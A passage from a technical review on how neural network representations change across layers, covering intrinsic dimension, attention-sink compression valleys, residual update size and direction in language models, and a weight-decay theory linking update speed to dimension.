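Cheng and colleagues trained small probes on each layer to find out what happens during this phase. Probes for sentence length and for the presence of particular words lost accuracy around the start of the phase. Probes trained to detect two swapped words or clauses, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one, generally reached their best accuracy, or close to it, within the phase and stayed there. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also levelled off within it. OPT is the most useful case because its dimension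 peaks late and the changes in probe accuracy also come late.

Shuffling the tokens of each text collection preserves word frequencies but destroys syntax and meaning. On shuffled text, dimension stayed low in every layer, so the architecture and vocabulary alone can't produce the peak. The peak also grew across Pythia's training checkpoints, which supports the same conclusion.

These results seem to contradict those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found the most meaningful representations where dimension was low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference may come partly from their using last tokens instead of averages, and trained probes instead of nearest neighbours. The choice between probes and neighbours can affect how layers compare. Suppose one direction separates positive from negative reviews, and 50 other directions vary just as much. A linear classifier can read the sentiment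 easily, but that direction accounts for only 2% of the average squared distance between reviews, so nearest neighbours often differ in sentiment. If a later layer shrinks the activations tenfold along the other 50 directions, the sentiment direction accounts for 67%, and neighbours mostly match. A linear classifier can read the sentiment at both layers, but the neighbour measure gives the lower-dimensional one a higher score.

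Cheng and colleagues also compared the peak with surprisal, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. Across 15 pairs of model and text collection, earlier peaks went with lower surprisal (rank correlation 0.65). Higher peaks did too, but only weakly (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each model contributes three of these points, so the effective sample is smaller than 15.

Other studies use the tokens inside a single text as rows. With this choice of rows, *intrinsic dimension of prompts in llms* reports that prompts with more surprising next tokens have higher dimension. This relationship has the opposite sign to the one found across models and text collections, but the results don't conflict because this one compares prompts. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 measurements take many rows from the same written solution, so their curves mix variation between texts with changes along a text and can't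 be treated as a replication of the high-dimensional phase.

### One long vector can make a valley

The rival explanation for low dimension in the middle layers is that a single token causes it. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the uncentred activation matrix for one prompt, with a row for each token. In many language models, this entropy drops steeply in the middle layers, forming a "compression valley". At about the same depth, many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute both effects to a massive activation at that token.

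Their proof of the link with entropy is short. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total squared length that the rows have along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that total is M + αR, where α is the fraction of R that lies along it. So

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

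The squared singular values add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the largest one therefore has a share of at least

p = (c + α)/(c + 1).

Entropy is greatest when the rest is spread evenly over the remaining r − 1 directions, where r is the rank. Whenever p is at least 1/r, this gives

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1).

As the first vector grows, p approaches 1 and the bound approaches zero. In the earlier example of 99 perpendicular vectors of length 1 and one of length 100, p is 0.990, and adding the long vector lowers the entropy from 6.63 bits to 0.14.

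In Pythia-410M, the bound is loose in the early layers and almost equal to the measured entropy in the middle ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 mathematics problems through six models of up to 8 billion parameters. The length of the first token's vector typically jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, and the entropy fell at the same point. The layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. They saw the same pattern in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, but used only one prompt.

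The causal tests used three smaller models: Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M. The tests deleted what the MLP adds to the first token at the layers where the massive activation forms, and left everything else in place. In Llama-3-8B, a single deletion at the first layer kept the first token's vector to at most twice the length of the others. Entropy, in the units of the paper's plots, stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks vanished. In the other two models the massive activation builds up in several steps, and only deleting the MLP's contribution at every step removed the entropy valley. The massive activation is less closely linked to attention sinks than to entropy, since in some cases the sinks persisted after the valley had gone.

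The theorem implies that the drop in entropy would disappear once the vector was short, unless something else was compressing the matrix. The ablation therefore shows that little else was compressing it, but it doesn't show that the model had been compressing the content of the other tokens.

The massive-activation explanation doesn't extend to the high-dimensional phase. Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B appear in both studies, but Cheng and colleagues used only last tokens, so their analysis excluded the first token's vector. Massive activations also hardly depend on the input, so if they caused the peak, it should have remained when the input was shuffled.

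### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as more than an artefact. They use the massive activation to mark the boundaries between three phases of the forward pass. Over roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention is spread out and mixes information between tokens. From 20% to 85%, the massive activation is present, the sinks stop most of the mixing, and the model works on a compressed representation. In the last 15%, the vectors become similar in length again, and attention narrows to particular positions, such as the previous token.

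Performance on different tasks gives this interpretation some support. Linear probes for sentence classification and similar tasks did best between 25% and 75% of the depth. Next-token prediction, read directly from each layer, kept improving to the end and often improved most in the last phase. The attention patterns are also evidence of a change in function, and this evidence doesn't depend on entropy. The claim that compression helps the probes is weaker, because it is based on compression and the best probe results occurring at the same depth.

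Gated attention can help test whether models need the compressed phase. A gate multiplies each component of the attention output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the token's current vector. In *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors*, Su (2026) trained models of about 450 million parameters with and without gates, and counted the principal components needed for 99% of the variance at each layer. In the standard model, this count fell and then rose again across the layers, a pattern that was not clearly present in the gated model. Gating also reduced average attention to the first token from 0.258 to 0.009. The gated model predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 compared with 14.79 for the standard model.

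Su suggests that gates filter out irrelevant context at every layer, which may remove the need for a separate compression phase. A simpler possibility is that gates prevent the long vector from forming. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates computed from the current representation nearly eliminate massive activations with little effect on perplexity, whereas fixed gates don't. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) also found smaller massive activations in a gated Pythia-410M. Either way, a language model of this size can predict text without the valley. Su's valley was fairly mild, however. Averaged over layers, the standard model needed 839 components and the gated one 880, so the standard model's matrix can't have been nearly one-dimensional through most of its depth.

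### Untrained networks and pooling

The estimated dimension can also fall with depth before training. Doimo found that in an untrained ResNet-152 it falls from 45 to 18 after the first convolution. During training, the familiar rise and fall appeared within the first 13 of 90 passes through the training data, and the remaining passes mostly lowered the dimension of the later layers.

Ansuini and colleagues found a nearly flat TwoNN curve in a VGG-16 with random weights. They attributed this to random layers acting roughly like rotations, which preserve distances and therefore dimension. Doimo's result shows that this doesn't hold for every architecture. A useful baseline has to come from an untrained copy of the same network, with the same inputs and estimator.

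Comparison with an untrained network is even more important for linear measures of dimension. When Ansuini and colleagues counted the principal components that hold 90% of the variance in each layer of VGG-16, the count changed across layers in roughly the same way with random weights as with trained ones. Someone who saw only the trained network's curve could have mistaken an effect of the architecture for a learned stage. The linear count was also much higher than the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension, at about 200 compared with 18 in the last hidden layer of the trained network.

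Pooling layers are one way architecture lowers dimension. They replace a patch of neighbouring positions with a single value, such as the average or the maximum, which discards variation within the patch whatever the weights are. When Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all positions on CIFAR-10, the estimates fell but the curve kept its general shape. Ansuini and colleagues measured the convolutional layers of VGG networks just after pooling, so part of the fall in dimension may come from pooling. Layer width alone can't explain the rise, because dimension in VGG-16 kept growing after the width had started to shrink. An untrained copy contains the same pooling layers, so the difference between its curve and the trained network's is more informative than either curve alone.

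### From a peak or valley to a stage

If a peak or valley is missing from the untrained copy and removing the longest vectors doesn't eliminate it, training has probably changed the geometry of the chosen activations at that depth, which makes it a good place to look for a stage boundary. Claiming that the layers on one side have the same function requires a separate measurement of what they contain. Probes provide that evidence for the high-dimensional phase, and the tunnel has it by definition, since probe accuracy determines where it starts. An entropy valley computed with the first token included is much weaker evidence of a shared function, because one vector can produce it even if the geometry of the other tokens' vectors doesn't change.

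Dimension can rise because a network is removing brightness, memorising random labels, or building a representation of a sentence, so the direction of the change doesn't identify what the layers are computing. The exact boundaries of a phase also depend partly on convention. Cheng and colleagues end their phase at the first inflection point after the maximum and use the dimension at that point to decide where the phase starts, so a different rule would move both boundaries.

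A stage boundary can also fall where the dimension curve has no feature. Doimo followed clusters of images through the same ResNet-152 and found a single cluster at layer 34, where dimension peaks. At layer 97 it had split into animals and objects, and clusters for the final categories emerged only around layer 140. The dimension curve has no readings between layers 34 and 142, so it could not have shown the split. Measuring dimension at every layer might not have revealed it either, because a cloud of points can divide in two without changing its local dimension.

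## How much each block changes the representation

A block's update shows how far, and in what direction, the block moves each activation. A dimension curve can't show this because it describes the whole set of activations at each layer. In most language models, the later updates are small compared with the residual stream, partly because the stream grows with depth.

### Length and direction

Let h(l) be the activation that a block receives and u(l) the update it adds. Most studies use one or more of four measures.

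| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute update size | ‖u(l)‖ | How much the block writes |
| Relative update size, r | ‖u(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖ | How large the write is compared with the stream |
| Update–stream cosine, c | u(l)·h(l) / (‖u(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖) | Strengthening (positive), erasure (negative) or a new direction (near zero) |
| Successive-update cosine | u(l)·u(l+1) / (‖u(l)‖ ‖u(l+1)‖) | Repeated movement in one direction |

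Together, r and c determine how much the stream grows and through what angle θ it rotates:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² (1 + 2rc + r²),  cos θ = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²).

The effect of an update half as long as the stream depends on its direction. If it points along the stream (c = 1), the stream becomes 50% longer and doesn't rotate. If it is perpendicular (c = 0), the stream becomes 12% longer and rotates by 27°. At c = −0.25, the stream rotates by 29° and its length stays the same, so a block can replace content without changing the stream's length.

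In the network that adds eight numbers in pairs, c is −0.5 in every round if the blocks erase the old values and 0 if they write the sums into spare slots. (These figures use dot products and squared lengths averaged over inputs.) With three equal blocks per round, the relative update size was almost constant, so it didn't show the boundaries between rounds. The successive-update cosine does show them, because it is 1 within a round and −0.25 from one round to the next. This cosine detects continued movement in one direction, but it can miss a repeated step, since every round here performs the same operation.

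For comparison, *Loop-$\mu$P* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied looped networks, which reuse their weights by applying the same stack of layers several times. Before training, stacks with independent weights added nearly perpendicular updates, so the stream's length grew as the square root of the number of stacks. A repeated stack added positively correlated updates, and the length grew in proportion to the number of passes. In trained models with eight passes, the updates of any two passes still had a positive cosine, except when one of them was the last pass. In an ordinary trained network of 48 layers, each update aligned mainly with those of nearby layers. Positive cosines between distant updates therefore suggest repeated work but do not prove it.

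### A hundred equal steps

Suppose the stream starts at length 1 and every block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The squared length grows by 1 each time, so block k receives a stream of length √k and has a relative update size of 1/√k.

| Block | Stream length before it | Relative update size | Rotation | Cosine between activations before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° | 0.71 |
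| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 27° | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 11° | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 6° | 0.995 |

The blocks' work does not change along the way, as the absolute update size stays at 1 and the update–stream cosine stays at 0. A steady fall in relative update size is therefore not evidence of a new stage, and neither is a high similarity between neighbouring activations. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to point out that, to overwrite the sum of L such vectors, a block would have to write one of length about √L.

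Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, work out this null case for a whole network. They compare the activation matrices of every pair of layers with a similarity score that ignores rotation and overall scale, then combine the scores into an "effective depth". This equals the number of layers L if all layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all the same up to rotation and scale. For updates that are uncorrelated and have the same covariance, the similarity between layers l and m (with l < m) is l/m, and the effective depth is

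2L / (L + 1).

This is below 2 for any L. A 32-layer network whose updates had nothing in common would score 1.94, so a low score doesn't show that most layers are idle.

Fifteen of the sixteen language models scored 20% to 44% below the reference value. The exception, Gemma-3-12B, also fell below it when all token vectors were scaled to the same length. Using each model's actual update sizes in the null case did not close the gap, but including the correlations between updates more than accounted for it. Real updates therefore overlap more than those in the null case.

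Such overlap can itself make the cosine between a block's update and the stream rise with depth. If every pair of unit vectors in the sum, including the initial one, has a cosine of 0.04, the update–stream cosine rises from 0.04 at the first block to 0.14 at the 25th and approaches 0.2 as more blocks are added. A slow rise is therefore also compatible with every block doing the same kind of work. An abrupt change of sign is much harder to explain this way.

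### Where the normalisation sits

Transformers contain normalisation steps, which rescale a token's vector to a standard length. Most current language models are "pre-norm", meaning that they normalise only the copy that a block reads:

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(Norm(h(l))).

A block's output doesn't automatically grow with the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains that all attention layers and MLPs start training with outputs of the same expected size. Later ones could learn to produce longer vectors, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) adds that normalisation removes the length of each token's vector from the block's input. The block can therefore match the size of its output to the stream only on average,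 so its output is too small for some tokens and too large for others.

The original transformer was "post-norm". *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives its rule as

h(l+1) = Norm(h(l) + F(h(l))).

A post-norm model resets the stream's length after every addition. If the standard length is 1 and each block writes a unit vector perpendicular to the stream, the relative update size is 0.77 at every block instead of declining with depth. The update–stream cosine is −0.38 even though no block has erased anything, because shrinking the sum back to length 1 has the same effect as partial erasure. It is therefore better to record what each block writes before the normalisation.

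Another design normalises both the input and the output of each block. *Peri-LN* (2025) describes the variance of the stream as staying roughly constant with depth in post-norm models, growing exponentially in pre-norm models and growing roughly linearly with this double normalisation. But *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that variance grew more with double normalisation than with pre-norm in models of 368 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The placement of the normalisation alone doesn't predict the growth, so a study should report the stream's length at every layer.

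Absolute update size corrects for the growth, since it stays flat in the null case, and it is the better measure of how much a block writes. The rotation angle is the better measure of how much that write affects later blocks, because the next block in a pre-norm model receives only the direction of the stream. As the stream grows, a write of constant length changes that direction less and less. Figliolia and Millidge built this distinction into an architecture that removes the part of each output parallel to the stream, so that what remains mainly rotates the stream. In their tests, standard models reached stream lengths up to 120 times greater than this architecture did.

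### Adding up the updates

The distance that an activation travels through the network depends on whether the updates reinforce each other. If D is the squared length of the total displacement, then

D = ‖Σ u(l)‖² = Σ ‖u(l)‖² + Σ u(j)·u(k), with the last sum over all j ≠ k.

Q is the sum of squared updates (twice the kinetic energy, if one treats depth as time), and C is the sum of cross terms. C is zero in the null case, positive when the updates reinforce each other on balance, and negative when they partly cancel.

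Zhou and Bordelon (2026), in *Sliding Networks*, applied this split to two GPT-2-sized language models with equal numbers of parameters, one with 12 blocks and the other with 24 blocks of half the size. (They use "stage" differently, to mean a single block.) Before training, C was less than 2% of Q in both models. The table gives the values after 15,000 training steps.

| | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
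|---|---|---|
| Q, sum of squared updates | 7.85 | 6.41 |
| C, cross terms | 1.85 | 3.92 |
| C/Q | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| D, squared total displacement | 9.70 | 10.33 |
| Mean cosine of adjacent updates | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| C after merging updates into six equal windows | −0.07 | −0.19 |

The deeper model looks far more coordinated by the ratio C/Q, but this ratio also depends on how finely the path is divided. One step of length 2 gives Q = 4 and C = 0, while two steps of length 1 in the same direction give Q = 2 and C = 2. When Zhou and Bordelon merged the updates so that each window covered a sixth of the depth, the cross terms almost vanished in both models. This suggests that the reinforcement was mostly local, which fits the alignment between nearby layers that Wang and colleagues found. The comparison rests on one training run per model and four texts, but any comparison between networks of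 different depth should use windows that cover equal fractions of each network.

### Image classifiers, 2017 and 2019

Jastrzębski and colleagues connected the direction of an update to the training loss. For a small update, the loss ℒ changes approximately as

ℒ(h + u) ≈ ℒ(h) + u·∂ℒ/∂h,

so the update lowers the loss if it points against the gradient. In four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine between update and gradient was negative at every block, and more strongly so at the later ones. They concluded that the later blocks perform iterative inference, moving the activation downhill on the loss.

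The size measurements support dividing some of these networks into early and late blocks. In the ten-block network whose first updates were up to twice the length of the activation, removing the first block ruined the predictions, while removing most later blocks had little effect. Early and late blocks differed less on both measures in ResNet-110 and a wide ResNet, which have learned projections between their resolution groups. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggest that these projections account for much of the change in the representation. They also found that the last few blocks of ResNet-110 often corrected images that the preceding block had narrowly misclassified.

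The gradient result is weaker evidence that the blocks perform gradient descent than it may seem. Any small update that improves the prediction must point partly against the gradient, however the block computes it. An exact step of gradient descent would have a cosine of −1, so a value that is only negative shows that the block improves the prediction but does not show how it does so.

Hauser (2019), in *On Residual Networks Learning a Perturbation from Identity*, trained ResNets with three resolution groups and 2 to 100 blocks per group on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the first two groups, earlier blocks made larger absolute updates than later ones. In the third, blocks at both ends made larger updates than those in the middle. A curve of update size over the whole network would therefore rise again near each boundary between groups.

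The total distance (the sum of the absolute update sizes) grew with depth and then levelled off at about 70 to 80 blocks per group. The mean relative update size fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of blocks in a group, and reached 0.1 between 32 and 48 blocks. In the null case, the mean falls more slowly. It is still 0.28 with 40 blocks and takes about 370 blocks to reach 0.1. Stream growth alone therefore doesn't explain Hauser's result. The deeper networks seem to have divided a fairly fixed amount of change into smaller steps.

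*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the middle layers of language models, where the angle between neighbouring activations shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. The angles at the first and last layers are large regardless of depth, which suggests that extra layers don't divide up the work these layers do.

### The second half of Llama

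Csordás and colleagues measured update size and direction in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 language models, mostly on school mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative update size was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between the update and the residual stream was near zero at the first layer, then mostly positive, then mostly negative until the middle, where it abruptly became positive.

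Steady growth of the stream can't produce such a drop, since the null case predicts a fall of only about 1% per block around the fortieth block. The change of sign is even better evidence because it doesn't depend on the stream's length. But the two signals aren't independent, because updates that point along the stream lengthen it faster, which makes the next updates relatively smaller.

Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as a sign that the block erases features and a positive one as a sign that it strengthens them. They note that this interpretation is limited because models probably store many features in overlapping directions, and because the cosine does not show a new feature that a block adds while erasing or strengthening another.

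Csordás and colleagues therefore tested the layers by skipping one at a time. Lad and colleagues had earlier deleted layers and used the effects on predictions to help define stages. Csordás and colleagues also measured how much the update of each later layer changed, as a fraction of its original length. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later updates substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the layers in the second half were about as important for the model's output as those in the first half. The later layers seem to contribute to the prediction without building much on each other.

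In a variant of their layer-skipping experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. From about the same depth, the logit lens, which applies the model's final read-out to an intermediate activation, gave predictions increasingly close to the final ones. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token.

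Stream growth probably explains part of the skipping result. Removing a block with a relative update size of 0.1 rotates the next block's input by only about 6°, so a small response is unsurprising whatever the removed block computes. Stream growth is unlikely to explain the whole result, since skipping the same layers did change the output. The design of the residual connections also matters. *DepthBench* (2026) found that activations grow more alike with depth in pre-norm models and several other designs, while attention residuals, which let a layer weight the outputs of earlier layers, preserve more varied transformations.

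The boundary in the middle isn't universal. It was less pronounced in the Qwen 3 models, and in Qwen 3 32B the early layers hardly built on each other until about layer 40, after which the model used all of them. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) nevertheless defines a model's effective depth as the point where the average cosine changes from negative to positive, which requires a single clear crossing.

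### Harder problems and later layers

If a model solves a problem step by step through its layers, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. The score did not rise for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required combining more facts. They also trained linear maps from the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of a 14-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers, though they tested only this pair.

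Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with a more controlled task in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* Each short story lists two to ten family relations, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends just before the word that states how two of the people are related. The number of relations sets the difficulty, and the answer is always a single token.

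In some of the larger pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens began to show the right answer several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then patched in the original activation at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. With longer chains, information about the changed relation generally began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer. It also reached the final token earlier, but not in stories with more varied relations.

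Training on the task made the pattern clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When Curth and colleagues trained all the weights, correct answers to harder stories emerged later in the network, especially in larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. When the researchers adjusted only the attention layers by adding small matrices, answers emerged at about the same depth for every chain length. Patching still showed that information mixed between tokens over more layers for longer chains.

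The two studies found similarly shaped update curves. In most of the pretrained models that Curth and colleagues measured, later updates were relatively smaller and pointed more along the residual stream, although Phi-1 showed the reverse trend in direction. The studies reached different conclusions about whether pretrained models adapt their use of depth to the problem. The choice of model can't fully explain this, because Llama-3.1-8B appears in both. Its depth score stayed flat in one study, but in the other it reached answers to easier stories at earlier layers.

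Differences between the measures could explain this. The depth score measures what a layer contributes to later tokens, whereas the logit lens is applied at the token just before the answer. A model could need more layers to settle a hard answer at that token and still pass information to later tokens from the same layers as it does for an easy one. Curth and colleagues instead point to the earlier work's loose definition of difficulty and its averaging over many tokens, which may also have hidden a small effect.

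Results from specialised training are mixed. Csordás and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised its depth score, but individual examples showed only marginal changes.

Curth and colleagues also compared update size and direction across chain lengths. In pretrained models, the differences were small and inconsistent between model families, even where the logit lens separated easy stories from hard ones. After training on the task, the cosine between the update and the residual stream was much lower for longer chains in almost every model. They interpret this as a sign of more new computation, but it could also reflect more erasure, since adding a component that opposes the stream lowers the cosine too.

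## Why dimension and update size should change together

Dimension and update size need not change together. In one of the eight-number networks, the relative update size stayed nearly constant while the rank fell from 8 to 1. But weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in most training, can link the two. *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning* (Jacot and Kaiser, 2024) analyzes the effect of such a penalty in a modified residual network. It predicts that layers holding a high-dimensional representation change it quickly, while layers at the lowest dimension the task allows hardly change it.

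### The price of copying

The theory began with networks without shortcuts, where a layer needs weights even to pass its input on unchanged. Copying k numbers takes a weight matrix with k ones on its diagonal, so its squared entries add up to k. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) defines a function's bottleneck rank as the smallest k for which the function can be split into two parts, one that reduces the input to k numbers and one that computes the output from them. Adding eight numbers has bottleneck rank 1, because the output depends only on their total.

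A very deep network can compute the first part in its early layers and the second in its last ones, and copy k numbers through the layers between. The copying then accounts for nearly all of the weight penalty, so the network with the smallest penalty copies as few numbers as possible. In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot (2023) proved that when such a network has the smallest possible weights, almost every weight matrix has k singular values close to 1 and the rest close to zero. This k equals the bottleneck rank for a large class of functions, and Jacot conjectures that it always does.

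In an experiment on synthetic data with bottleneck rank 2, adding layers lengthened the low-rank middle of the network and barely changed the two ends. This held only within certain ranges of depth. In each deeper range, the network settled at a lower rank, and beyond 25 layers training drove all the weights to zero. The tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found also grew when they deepened their perceptron, but still started at the same layer. The theory predicts this pattern, although their experiment doesn't show that the weight penalty caused it.

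### A residual network that leaks

An ordinary residual block copies for free, since with zero weights it leaves the activation alone. Jacot and Kaiser bring the price back by letting part of the activation leak away at every layer:

h(l+1) = (1 − ρL̃) h(l) + ρ W σ(h(l)).

σ sets negative entries to zero and appends a constant 1, which lets the weight matrix W include a bias. The step ρ is the share of the network's depth that the layer takes up, or 1/L for L equal layers. L̃ is the effective depth. With 50 layers and L̃ = 10, each layer keeps 80% of the activation it receives. Setting L̃ to zero gives an ordinary ResNet, and setting it to 50 gives a fully connected network, whose layers keep none of it.

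As the number of layers grows, the steps merge into a continuous path. Let p run from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and let A be the matrix of activations at p, with one column per training input (the transpose of the matrices used so far). Writing A′ for the rate at which A changes with p, the rule becomes

A′ = −L̃A + Wσ(A).

L̃ is called the "effective depth" because, in this equation, leakage of 10 over a path of length 1 is equivalent, up to constant factors, to leakage of 1 over a path of length 10. We can therefore study deeper networks by raising L̃, whatever the number of layers. Training minimises the squared error at the output plus a penalty, which is λ/(2L̃) times the squared entries of W, summed over the whole path.

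### Speed and the cost of identity

The penalty concerns weights, but one can rewrite it in terms of activations. To produce the change A′, the weights must satisfy Wσ(A) = L̃A + A′. They have to replace what leaks away and supply the change as well. Many matrices may do this, and a network with the smallest possible weights uses the smallest of them. Let ‖M‖_K stand for the size of the smallest weight matrix that turns σ(A) into M. Leaving out λ, the penalty at each point of the path is then

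(1/2L̃) ‖L̃A + A′‖²_K = (L̃/2) ‖A‖²_K + ⟨A, A′⟩_K + (1/2L̃) ‖A′‖²_K.

The last term is the kinetic energy, and ‖A′‖_K is the speed. Zhou and Bordelon's analysis used the ordinary length of each update to calculate kinetic energy, whereas this speed measures how large the weights must be to produce the change. Apart from the bias, the speed stays the same when the activations and their changes both double. The relative update size also has this property, but the speed uses a separate denominator for each direction. A change that depends on a weak signal contributes more to the speed because the weights have to amplify that signal.

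Jacot and Kaiser call ‖A‖²_K the cost of identity. It is the squared size of the smallest weight matrix that leaves the current activations unchanged. The middle term depends on the path through activation space but not on how fast the layers move along it, and it plays little part in what follows.

The smallest weights that leave the activations A unchanged have a squared size that measures the dimension of A. If no activation is negative, σ changes nothing, and (ignoring the bias) the smallest W with WA = A is the projection onto the directions that A occupies. If A has rank k, this projection has k singular values equal to 1 and the rest zero, so its squared size is k.

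Negative values break this equality. Suppose a single neuron takes the values 1 and −1 on two inputs. Applying σ turns these into 1 and 0. Recovering the original values then takes a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, so the cost is 5 although the rank is 1. Adding 1 to both original values makes them 2 and 0 and lowers the cost to 1. A weight penalty therefore favours non-negative representations. Jacot and Kaiser prove that at any local minimum of the cost that remains a local minimum when another neuron is added, all activations are non-negative and the cost equals the rank, even with the bias included.

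Away from such minima, the cost without the bias is still at least the square of the sum of A's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. This lower bound is the participation ratio with singular values in place of eigenvalues (the paper calls it a stable rank). For the earlier spectrum with eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the singular values are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the bound is 4.5.

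### How fast each layer should move

The link between speed and dimension follows from asking how a network should divide its depth. Suppose the route from input to output is given and only the pace remains to be chosen. Let v be the speed and C the cost of identity at some point on the route. A short piece of length ds uses up ds/v of the depth, so apart from the middle term it adds

(v/2L̃ + L̃C/2v) ds

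to the penalty. The total depth is 1, so spending more of it on one piece leaves less for the others. At the best pace, moving a little depth from one piece to another no longer saves anything, which requires

v²/2L̃ − L̃C/2 = H,

with the same H at every point. This is a conservation law of the kind that governs a rolling ball, with the cost of identity acting as negative potential energy. Jacot and Kaiser reach it by another route, through a pair of equations that describe the activations and the gradients together, and H is the Hamiltonian of those equations.

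Solving for the speed gives

v = L̃ √(C − c), where c = −2H/L̃.

Speed is the effective depth L̃ times the square root of the excess dimension. If the route has length ℓ, its average speed is ℓ, so the speed at its slowest point is at most ℓ. The constant c therefore lies below the smallest cost on the route by at most (ℓ/L̃)². This gap vanishes as the effective depth grows, provided ℓ stays bounded.

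With an effective depth of 10 and a bottleneck of dimension 5, the representation moves at speed 10 × √4 = 20 in a layer of dimension 9, at speed 10 in a layer of dimension 6, and hardly at all in a layer of dimension 5. The table shows how this affects the use of depth if c is 4.99 and the route covers the distances in the third column.

| Dimension | Speed | Distance covered | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
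| 9 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.85 | 85% |

The network covers most of the distance in 15% of its depth and moves slowly through the rest, at the lowest dimension. Jacot and Kaiser call this a separation of timescales. Doubling the effective depth would double the speed of the high-dimensional layers and further reduce their share of the depth. The square root also makes the fast part end abruptly. Going from dimension 9 to 6 only halves the speed, but losing one more dimension nearly stops the movement, so the update curve can show a sharper boundary than the dimension curve.

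Finding this in a leaky network requires measuring the change between successive activations, not the block's output. In this example, with 50 equal layers, the activations change by about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.02 per layer. The block's output never gets that small, because even in the slow layers it replaces the 20% that leaks away.

### When the terms are infinite

The derivation assumed that the cost of identity is finite, but Jacot and Kaiser found that this is rarely true in practice. For example, suppose the neuron with values 1 and −1 has the value −2 on a third input. σ maps both −1 and −2 to zero. If no other neuron separates those two inputs, no weight matrix can restore the difference, so the cost of identity is infinite.

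The total penalty at that point can still be zero. If the weights are zero, the values leak away and A′ = −L̃A. But A′ contains the same unreachable difference as A, so the kinetic energy is infinite too. The two infinities cancel in the sum, so splitting it into separate terms is no longer meaningful.

Jacot and Kaiser repair this by limiting how expensive any direction can be. For a non-negative representation with singular values s₁, s₂, … and no bias, the stabilised cost is

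s₁²/(s₁² + γ) + s₂²/(s₂² + γ) + …,

where γ is a small positive number. Directions much stronger than γ count as nearly 1 and much weaker ones as nearly 0, so the sum is a soft version of the rank. In the three-input example, the difference that σ destroyed adds 0.5/γ to the cost, which is large but finite.

The speed law still holds approximately. Jacot and Kaiser prove that the stabilised speed differs from L̃√(C − c) by at most 2L̃b√γ, where C is now the stabilised cost and b bounds the size of the backward gradients (scaled by 1/λ). For L̃ = 10, b = 1 and γ = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.2, which is small compared with speeds of 10 or 20 but not with a speed of 1. A smaller γ tightens the bound but lets the individual terms grow, so choosing γ is a compromise. Because the gradients can vary a lot between layers, Jacot and Kaiser recommend a separate γ for each layer, proportional to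 the squared largest singular value of σ(A).

### From 20 dimensions to 5 and back

To test the theory, Jacot and Kaiser needed a task whose bottleneck rank they knew. They composed two random fully connected networks, one mapping 20 dimensions to 5 and the other mapping 5 back to 20, and trained 50-layer leaky ResNets with various effective depths to imitate the combined function. The training set had 1,000 synthetic points. The ResNets were 200 neurons wide, with a linear map at each end to change the width.

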